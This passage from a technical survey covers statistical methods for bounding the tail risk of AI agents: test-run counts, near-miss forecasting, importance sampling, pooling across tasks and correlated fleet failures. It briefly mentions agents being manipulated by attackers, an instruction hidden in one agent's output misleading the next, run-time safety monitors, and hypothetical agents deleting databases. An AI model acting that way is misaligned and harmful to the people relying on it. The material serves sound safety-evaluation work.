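So far, we have assumed that the loss distributions of agents A and B are known. A real evaluator has only a record of test runs, which usually doesn't include the most important cases. The evaluator can draw some conclusions about the tail from this record without further assumptions, but others require a model of the tail, access to the system's internals, or an upper limit on the loss.

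### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agent completes n independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, a clean record has probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 20 is about 3. The evaluator can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n, since any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. A clean test of 300 runs limits the rate to 1%. Limiting it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs, and the 0.001% ceiling for catastrophes in the earlier three-class ladder would take about 300,000.

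Good agents often fail such a test. An agent that fails once in 20,000 runs has half the failure rate allowed by a standard of one in 10,000, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. An agent would need a true failure rate of about one in 585,000 to have a 95% chance. The evaluator could allow one failure and extend the test to about 47,000 runs, which gives the same confidence and raises the first agent's chance of passing to 32%.

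A limit on the failure rate gives a limit on expected shortfall (ES) only if the evaluator also knows the largest possible loss, M. After a clean test,

ES_α ≤ M × min{ 1, (3/n)/(1 − α) }.

If the largest possible loss, M, is 1,100, then 10,000 test runs with no failures limit the 99% expected shortfall (ES) to 33. This limit is proportional to M, so if a deleted database could cause a loss of 11,000, the same test results limit the ES only to 330.

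Comparing A with B therefore takes many runs. Suppose an evaluator knows how often A makes mistaken refunds, but not whether it ever deletes a database. Even if A deletes no database in 10,000 runs, it could still delete one on 0.03% of tasks, which would make its 99% ES about 43, compared with 20 for B. The evaluator would need about 33,000 runs without a deletion to show that A's ES is lower than B's.

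All these figures depend on the assumptions that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and that the agent behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested. The Princeton study's 130 airline runs, for example, may provide little more information than 26 runs, because each task appears five times.

### How few runs reach the tail

| Test runs | Runs in the worst 1% | Runs in the worst 0.1% | Chance that a test of agent B contains no disaster |
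|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 30 | 5% |

With 1,000 runs, an evaluator estimates the 99% ES by averaging the ten worst losses. About 90% of tests of agent B contain no disaster, and the estimate is then usually around 9. About 9% contain one, and the estimate is then around 119. The true value is 20, but no test of this size can give an estimate between 10 and 110. With 10,000 runs, the estimate is around 9, 20 or 31, depending on whether the test contains no disaster, one or two.

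The 99% value at risk (VaR) is also uncertain. B's true value is 0, but about 30% of tests with 1,000 runs contain more than ten failures, which moves the estimate to 10. The error exceeds 10 only if more than ten runs are disasters, which almost never happens.

Chen and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of an ES estimate from a large sample:

standard error = SD(max(L, VaR_α)) / ((1 − α)√n),

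where SD is the standard deviation. For B at 99%, this is 11 with 10,000 runs, more than half of the ES itself. Reducing it to 2 would take about 305,000 runs.

Evaluators also have to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. If 10,000 runs of B contain 90 mistaken refunds and no disaster, the formula gives an ES of 9 with a standard error of 0.9. The 95% confidence interval, about 7 to 11, excludes the true value. The estimate looks most precise in the tests that missed the disaster. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes that treating the estimated VaR as the true VaR also understates the error.

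### How much one extreme case should count

Whether ES counts as robust depends on how one measures robustness. Cont and colleagues, whose work Emmer and colleagues discuss, judge an estimator by how much it changes when someone adds one observation to the data. Adding a large loss x to n runs raises the estimated ES by about

(x − VaR_α) / (n(1 − α)),

which has no upper limit. VaR moves at most to the next loss in the sorted list, however large x is.

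Cont and colleagues found that 99% ES is less sensitive when the analyst fits a normal or Laplace distribution than when they average the observed losses. Fitting a normal distribution would not help with agent B. For 10,000 runs without a disaster, the normal fit gives an ES of 2.6, and averaging the worst 100 losses gives 9. If one of the runs is a disaster, the normal fit gives 29.6 and the average gives 20. The normal fit is therefore both less accurate and more sensitive.

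ES is robust in another sense, which Emmer and colleagues prefer. If grading errors average ε per task, they can change ES by at most ε/(1 − α). At 99%, an average error of 0.01 changes ES by no more than 1, whether the error is spread across 10,000 tasks or comes from grading one of them 100 too high.

Emmer and colleagues also point out that a 99% ES from 100,000 simulated losses uses 1,000 of them, while VaR depends on the few nearest the 99,000th. This is a good argument for ES when simulation takes little compute and most tail losses are of similar size. It is weaker for B, because about ten of those 1,000 losses would account for more than half of the ES. Cont and colleagues found that the kind of robustness they studied conflicts with subadditivity, so an evaluator who wants the sum of separate risk figures never to understate the combined risk has to accept some sensitivity to single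 cases.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A run without a failure may still show how close the system came to one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such near misses to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. The method starts with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 times and otherwise refuses, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, but a single answer would almost certainly be a refusal.

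The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query and convert it into a risk score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p.
2. Sort the scores. In a test of m queries, the highest score represents roughly the top 1/m of queries, the next highest the top 2/m, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
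4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment. The forecast score is −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns, one of which gives a straight line on this scale.

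Suppose the line gives a score of −2.2 for the one-in-100 query and −1.5 for the one-in-1,000 query, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.012% and 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.7 to the score, so the one-in-100,000 query has a score of −0.1, or a probability of 33%. From a test of 1,000 queries in which the worst one succeeded about 1% of the time, we would predict that a deployment 100 times larger will include a query that succeeds about a third of the time.

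Deployment can also be dangerous when each query has only a small probability of eliciting a harmful answer, because these probabilities accumulate over many queries. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the probability of at least one harmful answer.

The main experiments covered requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

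Across all sizes, the forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them missed by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the method's average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and they drew test and deployment queries from the same source. Their method forecasts the probability of a failure but not its severity.

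### Why forecasts can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show where the forecast's error comes from:

forecast − actual highest score = rank noise + curvature − missing kinds + a remainder.

Rank noise arises because the method assigns each score a fixed rarity based on its rank. It sets the share of queries that would exceed the highest of m scores at 1/(m + 1), but the true share varies from sample to sample. With ten points, this tends to make the forecast too high. The distribution of the noise differs between models only in scale.

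Curvature is the error from using a straight line where the true relationship bends. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line as queries become rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.

The remaining term matters most for rare disasters, because a test may contain no example of the kind of task that causes the worst failures. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. A test of 96 grids contained 0.15 of these trap-filled grids on average, while a deployment of 1,920 contained about three. A line fitted to the safe grids can't predict what happens on the trap-filled ones. Agent B may have the same problem. If it deletes databases only during maintenance work, near misses on refund tasks may be no help in estimating that risk.

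The forecasts also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all 11 models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set.

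One solution is to fine-tune the model to make the forecast more accurate. Training repeatedly splits the tasks at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error. However, this can also reduce the error by making the model more dangerous. In one version of the training, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability that the model would leak a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore applies a correction to a task's score only if it would lower that score.

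This training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and 14 on the grids, so the error itself fell roughly 8-fold and 4-fold. It also greatly lowered the highest probability of a leak. On the grids, ordinary training on the task reduced the squared error by a factor of 15, so the special objective had no advantage until the researchers also calibrated the forecasts. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 test sets.

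Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on new tasks of the same kinds used in training. Their results don't show that a forecast would become accurate for a kind of disaster that nobody thought to include.

### Making failures more common

An evaluator can also make failures more frequent during testing and then correct the estimate for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show why ordinary sampling is not enough. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer, but sampling at that rate requires more than three million answers from each model.

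Their method, importance sampling, draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often. It estimates the original model's rate of harm as the average of

h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the answer's probability under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model gives each of those answers 5,000 times as often. About 250 of 500 samples will then be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000, and the estimate is 250/5,000/500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answer.

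Angell and colleagues alter a model by adding the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless examples to its activity as it writes. If the altered model differs too much from the original, the sample weights become very uneven and the estimate becomes unstable, so they bring it closer to the original, for example by switching back to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including estimates of rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

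The comparison is less exact for the rarest harms. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0003% to 0.056%, so the benchmark itself could be wrong by a factor of five or more. If the altered model used in importance sampling rarely produces one kind of harm that the original can produce, most tests will miss that harm and the estimate will usually be too low, even though it is correct on average.

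Small changes in wording can also change the estimate a lot. Another model wrote 25 paraphrases of each request. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 0.15%. A rate measured on one wording is therefore poor evidence of how often users will get harmful answers.

The same weights could be used to estimate ES. An evaluator would replace h(x) with a graded loss and apply the weights inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula:

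ES_α = min over c of { c + E_q[(p/q) × max(L − c, 0)]/(1 − α) }.

This would be harder for an agent than for a single answer. The weights multiply at each step, so small differences between the two models can make the weights very uneven over a long run. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of harm.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events without access to the tested model's internals. The method sets a series of rising severity thresholds and, after each one, searches for new prompts near those that passed it. Passing the next threshold is then fairly common at every stage, and the method multiplies the pass rates to estimate the probability of the rare event. If 10% of prompts pass at each of the first three stages and 20% pass at the fourth and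 last, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%.

The researchers applied this method to excessively long and repetitive answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. They generated prompts from random points in another model's representation of words, and they describe the results as controlled reference measures, not estimates for real use. The method also needs a severity score with intermediate values. Agent B's losses jump from 10 to 1,100, so an evaluator would need to score how close B came to deleting a database.

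### Estimating the shape of the tail

Some analysts go further and estimate how quickly large losses become rarer. The usual approach takes the losses above a high threshold and fits

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. A negative ξ means that losses have an upper limit. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential, a positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and if ξ is 1 or more the mean is infinite.

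Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether the tail index distinguishes language models with similar means and similar 90% ES. The study tested four models on prompts from a standard toxicity benchmark and scored their answers from 0 to 1 with the Detoxify classifier. Zhou set four rules in advance: the two models had to be similar enough to compare, the data had to include enough extreme cases, the curve had to fit the data, and the result had to remain stable when the threshold moved.

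These checks caught several false results. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input appeared to change the tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the change was 0.009. The pilot had passed the test of fit even though only 100 answers were above its threshold. Zhou's formula requires at least 7,860 prompts per model to detect a difference of 0.2 and 31,400 to detect a difference of 0.1, because halving the difference quadruples the number of prompts needed.

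Another error arose because the scores were capped at 1. Many toxic answers scored close to that maximum, which distorted the fit. The initial estimates of ξ ranged from about 0.9 to 1.2, and the highest would imply an infinite mean, which is impossible for a capped score. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, ξ was between about −0.18 and 0 at the highest threshold. One pair of models then seemed to differ at one of the five thresholds, but the difference was not stable at neighbouring thresholds.

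No pair passed every check. Only one pair was similar enough to compare at the main threshold, and its tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the required minimum of 0.10. The procedure would detect a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time, so the tails may still differ in shape. The study does show that a few thousand runs are too few to rank models reliably by tail index.

### Guarantees from a finite sample

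Conformal methods use losses from a calibration sample to calculate an upper limit on risk that holds with a chosen confidence, without assuming anything about the shape of the tail. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) does this for VaR, ES and any other weighted average of quantiles by first finding a limit for the whole loss distribution. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies such limits to a model's losses under different prompts.

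Limits that cover the whole distribution can be very loose in the tail. The simplest version that Chen and colleagues test raises the level of every quantile by √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of runs and 1 − δ is the confidence. At 95% confidence, this increase exceeds one percentage point when n is below about 18,400, so the limit on the 99% ES is the largest possible loss. With 30,000 runs of agent B, including the expected three disasters, the limit is still about 875, although the true value is 20.

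Chen and colleagues' main method is much tighter, but its guarantee holds only as the sample grows large. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with 200 calibration cases. It kept the 80% ES below the target in about 84% of trials, when it should have done so in at least 90%.

Shi and colleagues' method has a guarantee for finite samples. The n calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 intervals. If new losses come from the same distribution, every way of dividing them among the intervals is equally likely. The method treats each new loss as if it were at the top of its interval, calculates ES for the possible arrangements and finds a limit that holds in at least 90% of them. In tests on medical images, photographs and emotions in text, it kept the 80% ES below the target in 92% to 96% of trials. Older methods with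 finite-sample guarantees kept it below the target in every trial but were far more conservative. On the photographs, with a target of 0.4, the average gap between the ES and the target was 0.325 for one of the older methods and 0.082 for the new one.

The top interval runs from the largest observed loss to the largest possible one. With 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of future losses will fall in this interval in the long run, the same limit that n test runs without a failure would give. For an agent with no losses in 10,000 runs and a maximum loss of 1,100, Shi and colleagues' approach would therefore also give an upper limit of about 33 for the 99% ES. No such limit exists if losses have no known maximum, and the guarantee fails if real tasks differ from the calibration cases.

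### When the average loss is infinite

For some models of severity, the mean is infinite. Suppose that when an agent fails, the probability of a loss above x is x^(−0.5) for every x of at least 1. The 99% VaR of a failure is then 10,000, but the mean and ES are infinite. *Impact of Insurance for Operational Risk* (2010) describes the same combination of finite VaR and infinite ES in a family of models for banks' operational losses. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* says that an analysis of actual operational losses found distributions with infinite means.

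A sample average is always finite, so it can't show the evaluator that the true mean is infinite. In this example, the largest of 100 losses is typically around 20,000, which alone adds about 200 to the average. The largest of 10,000 losses is typically around 200 million and adds about 20,000. The average therefore grows with more testing instead of settling down. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) notes that the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual confidence intervals, assumes a finite mean. An infinite ES is also hard to interpret as a capital reserve.

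Real losses have some upper limit, such as the value of everything the agent could destroy. If that limit is M, the mean in this example is finite and equals 2√M − 1, which is about 2,000 for a limit of 1 million and about 20,000 for a limit of 100 million. The result depends mainly on the assumed limit, which the evaluator should state beside the estimate.

### What each test budget allows

An evaluator can put an upper confidence limit on VaR, but not on ES, without knowing the loss distribution or the maximum loss. The largest loss in n independent runs is at least VaR_α with probability at least 1 − α^n, so after 299 runs the evaluator can use the largest observed loss as an upper limit on the 99% VaR with 95% confidence. This method also works for severity grades.

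| Test runs | Highest VaR level that the largest observed loss limits | Limit on 99% ES after a clean test, if no loss exceeds 1,100 | Standard error of agent B's 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 1,100 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 330 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 33 | 11 |
| 30,000 | 99.99% | 11 | 6.4 |
| 300,000 | 99.999% | 1.1 | 2.0 |

B's mean is as hard to estimate as its 99% ES. The ES is 100 times the mean, so both have the same percentage error, about 55% with 10,000 runs. The worst case is even harder to estimate, because the largest observed loss is only a lower bound on it.

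With a few hundred runs, an evaluator can support a limit on the 99% VaR or on the frequency of common failures. With 10,000 runs, the evaluator can also measure the ES of mistaken refunds. Near misses and importance sampling can help estimate the risk of deleted databases if the evaluator already knows what kind of failure to look for.

Testing dangerous tasks separately can save even more runs. Suppose only one task in 100 gives an agent access to the database. If the agent completes 300 of those tasks without a deletion, its deletion rate on them is at most 1% with 95% confidence, and its rate across all tasks is at most 0.01%. Establishing the same limit with randomly chosen tasks would take 30,000 runs. This method works only if the evaluator knows how common the dangerous tasks are and the agent really has no access to the database on the others.

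## Combining tasks, steps and deployments into one figure

An agent may handle both refunds and database maintenance, take dozens of steps to finish one job, and work for a thousand companies at once. Test results usually cover one kind of task, one step or one deployment, so evaluators have to combine them, by either pooling or summing. Pooling describes the loss from a single task that could be of any kind, using a mixture of the loss distributions for each kind, weighted by how common that kind is. Summing adds the harm from several tasks that all take place. Subadditivity, the axiom that value at risk (VaR) violates and expected shortfall (ES) satisfies, applies only to sums, so it guarantees nothing about pooled results.

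### Pooling different kinds of task

Suppose an agent performs 100 equally common kinds of task. One kind always causes a loss of 100, and the other 99 are harmless.

| Calculation at the 99% level | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 100 separate figures | 1 | 1 |
| One task of a random kind (pooling) | 0 | 100 |
| One task of every kind (summing) | 100 | 100 |

The average ES is 1, but the pooled ES is 100. Suppose there are 10,000 tasks, 100 of each kind. Calculating ES separately for each kind selects the worst task of each, which gives one loss of 100 and 99 losses of 0. Pooling selects the worst 100 tasks overall, all of which belong to the dangerous kind. No selection of 100 tasks can have a higher average loss than the worst 100, so the average of the separate figures can never exceed the pooled ES.

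Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, proves this for any number of kinds of task in any proportions, and extends it to spectral measures. The average and the pooled figure are equal if every kind of task has the same VaR at the chosen level. The result also has a short proof using the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which minimizes the total cost over the reserve c. Pooling requires one reserve for all kinds of task, while separate calculations use the best reserve for each kind, so their average cost is the same or lower.

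Pooling can raise or lower VaR, because VaR is neither convex nor concave under mixing, as *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) notes. In the table, pooling lowered it from 1 to 0. But pooling raises VaR from an average of 50 to 100 when two kinds of task are equally common, one loses 100 on 3% of occasions, and the other is harmless.

Reporting the highest separate ES instead of the pooled ES can understate the risk. Suppose one kind of task loses 100 on 0.5% of occasions and nothing otherwise, while another always loses 50. Each has a 99% ES of 50. If they are equally common, the worst 1% of all tasks consists of 0.25% with a loss of 100 and 0.75% with a loss of 50, so the pooled ES is 62.5.

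The simplest remedy is to pool all the runs before calculating anything. If different teams hold the data, they can agree on several values of c and report the average amount by which their losses exceed each one, counting losses below c as zero. For each c, a central office can weight these averages by how common each kind of task is, sum them, divide by 1 − α and add c. The result is never below the pooled ES, and equals it at the c that gives the lowest result.

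### Weighting tasks by expected use

Pooling needs a weight for each kind of task, and the weights should follow expected use instead of the make-up of the test. Suppose agent B spends 99% of its tasks on refunds and 1% on database maintenance, and can delete the database only during maintenance. Its overall failure rates then imply a mistaken refund on about 0.91% of refund tasks and a deletion on 1% of maintenance tasks. Customers who use it differently face very different risks:

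| Share of tasks that are maintenance | B's 99% ES |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 10% | 118 |
| 50% | 555 |

A benchmark with equal numbers of refund and maintenance tasks would therefore overstate the usual customer's ES by a factor of almost 28, and one without maintenance tasks would miss the disaster. A developer could publish the loss distribution for each kind of task so that customers can apply their own weights.

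The test may still include a larger share of dangerous tasks than real use does. Suppose an evaluator runs 5,000 tasks of each kind. Each maintenance run gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each refund run gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. To calculate the 99% ES, the evaluator sorts the runs by loss and takes the worst ones until their weights make up 1% of the total. This test should contain about 50 deletions, which together count as one task in 10,000. The typical error in the estimated deletion rate is about 14%, compared with about 100% in a test of 10,000 tasks drawn at random from ordinary use.

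### From single steps to whole runs

The harm from an agent's run is the sum of the harm from its steps. Suppose a run has 20 steps, and each step independently has a 0.5% chance of causing a loss of 100. Each step's 99% VaR is 0, but 9.5% of runs cause harm, and a run's 99% VaR is 100. Limiting each step's VaR to 0 therefore doesn't keep the run's VaR at 0.

ES gives a usable but loose limit. Each step has a 99% ES of 50, so the run's ES cannot exceed 20 × 50 = 1,000. The actual figure is about 146, and it would reach 1,000 only if all 20 steps always failed together. To keep a run's ES no higher than 50 without knowing how the steps are related, an operator must limit each step's ES to 2.5, which here means a failure rate of 0.025% per step.

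Judging steps in isolation can also miss harm. An agent might look up a customer's address in one step and paste it into a public document ten steps later, and neither action alone would look obviously wrong. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 agent runs in high-stakes settings, criticizes step-level evaluation for this reason. It adds that a verdict on a complete run comes too late to stop anything, so it tests whether a monitor can detect a growing risk during the run.

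The share of unsafe runs can depend heavily on how long the runs are. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests automatically, tested five models on 180 scenarios in which an attacker tries to manipulate an agent. When the maximum number of exchanges was raised from four to ten, the share of unsafe runs rose from 62.9% to 80.0% for "long-horizon instability", in which small errors accumulate, but only from 30.9% to 35.5% across 14 other kinds of risk.

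Both increases are smaller than the formula 1 − (1 − h)^T predicts. The formula assumes that every exchange carries the same independent risk, which would have given rates of about 92% and 60% after ten exchanges. A likely reason for the difference is that scenarios vary, so an agent that has resisted an attack for four exchanges is probably facing one that it can resist for ten. Evaluators can avoid guessing how the risk accumulates by measuring complete runs of realistic length.

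### Time consistency

Someone supervising a long run may assess its risk at the start and again partway through. Time consistency requires that if one plan will look riskier than another at the later check, whatever happens in between, it also looks riskier at the start.

*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) gives a small example in which a coherent measure fails this test. A process moves up or down twice, and causes a loss of 100 if the two moves differ. The chance of moving up is the same both times, but it could be 40% or 60%, and the measure is the higher of the two expected losses. At the start, the expected loss is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 48 for either chance. After the first move, the higher expected loss is 0.6 × 100 = 60, whichever way the process moved. The measure therefore rates the process as less risky than a certain loss of 50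 at the start, but always as riskier after the first move.

Pooling makes ES inconsistent over the course of a run. The two kinds of task that each had an ES of 50 had a pooled ES of 62.5. If an agent discovers only partway through a run which kind it is facing, a supervisor with a limit of 60 would reject the run at the start but approve it at the later check in either case.

The usual way to make a measure time-consistent is to work backwards. The evaluator applies the measure to the last step, treats the result as a certain loss, applies the measure to the step before, and continues to the start. Every time-consistent measure has this form. Cheridito and Stadje (2009), in *Time-inconsistency of VaR and time-consistent alternatives*, show that VaR composed this way is time-consistent but still not coherent, while ES composed this way is both. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) describes the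 same method for ES.

Composition can produce strange figures, however. For the run of 20 steps:

| Method at the 99% level | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| Applied once to the whole run | 100 | 146 |
| Composed step by step | 0 | 1,000 |

Composed VaR ignores the accumulation of risk entirely, because it leaves out a 0.5% chance of failure at every step. Composed ES treats each step as if it were going badly. Managers told Iancu and colleagues that they suspected such figures were too cautious, but they aren't always. In the example of the two kinds of task, composed ES is 50 and ordinary ES is 62.5. Iancu and colleagues show that an evaluator can guarantee an upper limit by using the worst possible loss for the last stage and ES for the earlier stages, which gives 100 in that example.

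Ordinary ES of the whole run is easier to interpret when comparing two agents on completed runs, and no later decision can conflict with it. Time consistency matters when a person or program decides during the run whether the agent may continue. The mean is always time-consistent, and so is the entropic measure if its aversion parameter stays fixed.

### Choosing a chain of agents

Developers often divide a job among several specialised agents, and may have a choice of agents for each part. In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) look for the chain of agents with the lowest VaR. They represent the choices as a graph in which each edge is an agent and each path from start to finish is a way of doing the job. In one example, a drone can reach a room by two routes, with a different agent flying each section.

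One approach defines the loss of a chain as the largest loss of any agent in it. This suits a drone, whose safety depends on how close it ever comes to an obstacle, but it understates costs that add up. If two agents each waste $10, it gives a loss of $10 instead of $20.

The number of possible chains can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so testing every one soon becomes impractical. Shabadi and Alur avoid this by dividing a risk budget ε, the allowed probability of a larger loss, among the agents, much as a frequency limit can be divided among tasks. If agent i gets a share ε_i, then, however the failures are related,

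VaR_{1−ε}(max(L₁, …, L_m)) ≤ max over i of VaR_{1−ε_i}(L_i), where ε₁ + … + ε_m = ε.

Their algorithm, BucketedVaR, searches for a good chain and a good division of the budget at once:

1. It divides the budget ε into equal portions, such as 100 portions of 0.1% each for a 90% VaR.
2. It works through the graph from the start. At each point, and for each amount of budget spent so far, it samples the behaviour of the agents that lead there and estimates their VaR.
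3. It takes the larger of the latest agent's VaR and the figure already stored for the earlier part of the chain, and keeps the chain for which this is lowest.
4. At the finish, it returns the chain stored for the full budget.

The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated navigation, robotic manipulation and box-carrying tasks, with agents trained by reinforcement learning. It chose the same chain as an exhaustive search on every benchmark, and its estimates stayed within a couple of percentage points of the intended quantile. On a chain of eight agents, it gave one agent 23% of the budget and another nothing. Estimates remained accurate for chains of up to 40 agents.

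The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. A chain of eight agents has a graph with at least nine points. For a nine-point graph, using 10,000 samples and 100 portions guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimated 90% VaR is at least roughly the 64% quantile. Reducing the allowance for sampling error to one percentage point would take about seven million samples.

The algorithm also estimates ES by averaging VaRs, so it has the same weakness for rare disasters as Emmer and colleagues' average of four VaRs. Even with a 1% budget split into 100 portions, it estimates agent B's ES as 9, when the actual value is 20.

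Correlation makes the VaR estimate too cautious. If eight identical agents always have the same loss, the chain's 90% VaR is the 90% VaR of one agent, but dividing the budget equally among them would use the 98.75% VaR. In a separate test with artificial losses, the estimates were reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 but failed at 1. Shabadi and Alur argue that losses are independent when they measure behaviour instead of task success. That is doubtful for language-model agents, since an instruction hidden in one agent's output can mislead the next, and agents built on the same model may share its weaknesses.

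### A thousand deployments of one model

Suppose 1,000 companies each run a copy of the same agent, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of failing this month. The expected number of failures is one. The tail depends on how many of the failures have a common cause:

| Source of each deployment's risk | 99% VaR, in failures | 99% ES, in failures |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4 | 4.4 |
| One tenth from a shared flaw | 4 | 14 |
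| Half from a shared flaw | 3 | 53 |
| All from a shared flaw | 0 | 100 |

The shared flaw makes all 1,000 deployments fail together. As the flaw accounts for more of the risk, VaR falls from 4 to 0 while ES rises from 4.4 to 100. Testing a single deployment cannot show which row applies, because each deployment fails 0.1% of the time in all four rows. An evaluator needs records of failures across deployments, or knowledge of what the deployments share, such as a model, a prompt or a tool. Without either, the evaluator can add up the ES of each deployment to get a safe upper limit. Each deployment has an ES of 0.1, so the limit for all 1,000 is 100.

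Nagaraj and Lee prove a general result about a "fleet" of agents that share a foundation model, the large model on which developers build particular agents. They write the harm done by agent k as

L_k = a_k J + ξ_k.

J is the common shock, which equals M with probability p and is otherwise 0. The number a_k measures how strongly the shock affects agent k, and averages 1 across a large fleet. The agent's own harm, ξ_k, has mean μ and finite variance, and is independent of the shock and of the other agents. If p is no greater than 1 − α, the ES of the average harm per agent approaches

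M × p/(1 − α) + μ

as the fleet grows. The agents' own failures average out to μ, but the shock affects the whole fleet at once, so adding agents doesn't dilute it.

With the illustrative values M = 1, p = 3%, μ = 0.15 and α = 95%, the expected harm per agent is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18, but the ES never falls below 0.03/0.05 + 0.15 = 0.75, however large the fleet. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave an ES of 0.752. Without the shock, the ES would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew. The hardest value to estimate is p, because few shared failures have happened.

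The theorem also assumes that the shock's probability and severity stay the same as the fleet grows. Nagaraj and Lee argue later in the same work that growth could raise the floor, because a larger fleet is a more valuable target and attacking the shared model may cost no more.

Using several models makes it less likely that all deployments fail together, but ES at the wrong level won't show this benefit. Suppose the 1,000 deployments use ten models instead of one, with 100 deployments each, and each model has an independent 0.1% chance of a flaw that makes all its deployments fail. The chance of any failure is then just under 1%, so the 99% ES is still 100 times the mean, or 100 failures. The 99.9% ES, however, drops from 1,000 failures to about 104.

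### Agents that influence one another

Agents built on different models can still fail together if they respond to one another. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, no common shock affects the agents directly, but each one copies part of the average behaviour of the others. This multiplies harm by 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the share each agent copies. If λ is constant, the average harm rises but the fluctuations still average out. But if agents copy one another more under stress, such as when time is short, the whole fleet becomes more harmful at once.

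If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in a stressed state that occurs 3% of the time, and μ is still 0.15, the expected harm per agent is about 0.17 and the 95% ES approaches 0.29. Splitting the agents into 16 groups that experience stress independently reduces the gap between the two figures from 0.12 to 0.02. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ under stress a conjecture. They cite an experiment in which language models followed their own information more often than finance professionals did. This suggests that λ is low in ordinary conditions, but nobody has measured λ under stress.

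Failures can also spread from agent to agent. If each compromised agent compromises β others on average, outbreaks stay small when β is below 1. When β is above 1, an outbreak can reach a share S of a large fleet, where S = 1 − exp(−βS). With β = 2, S is about 80%. Dividing the fleet into 16 isolated segments limits an outbreak that starts with one agent to 5% of the fleet, although an attacker who gets into every segment can still reach 80%.

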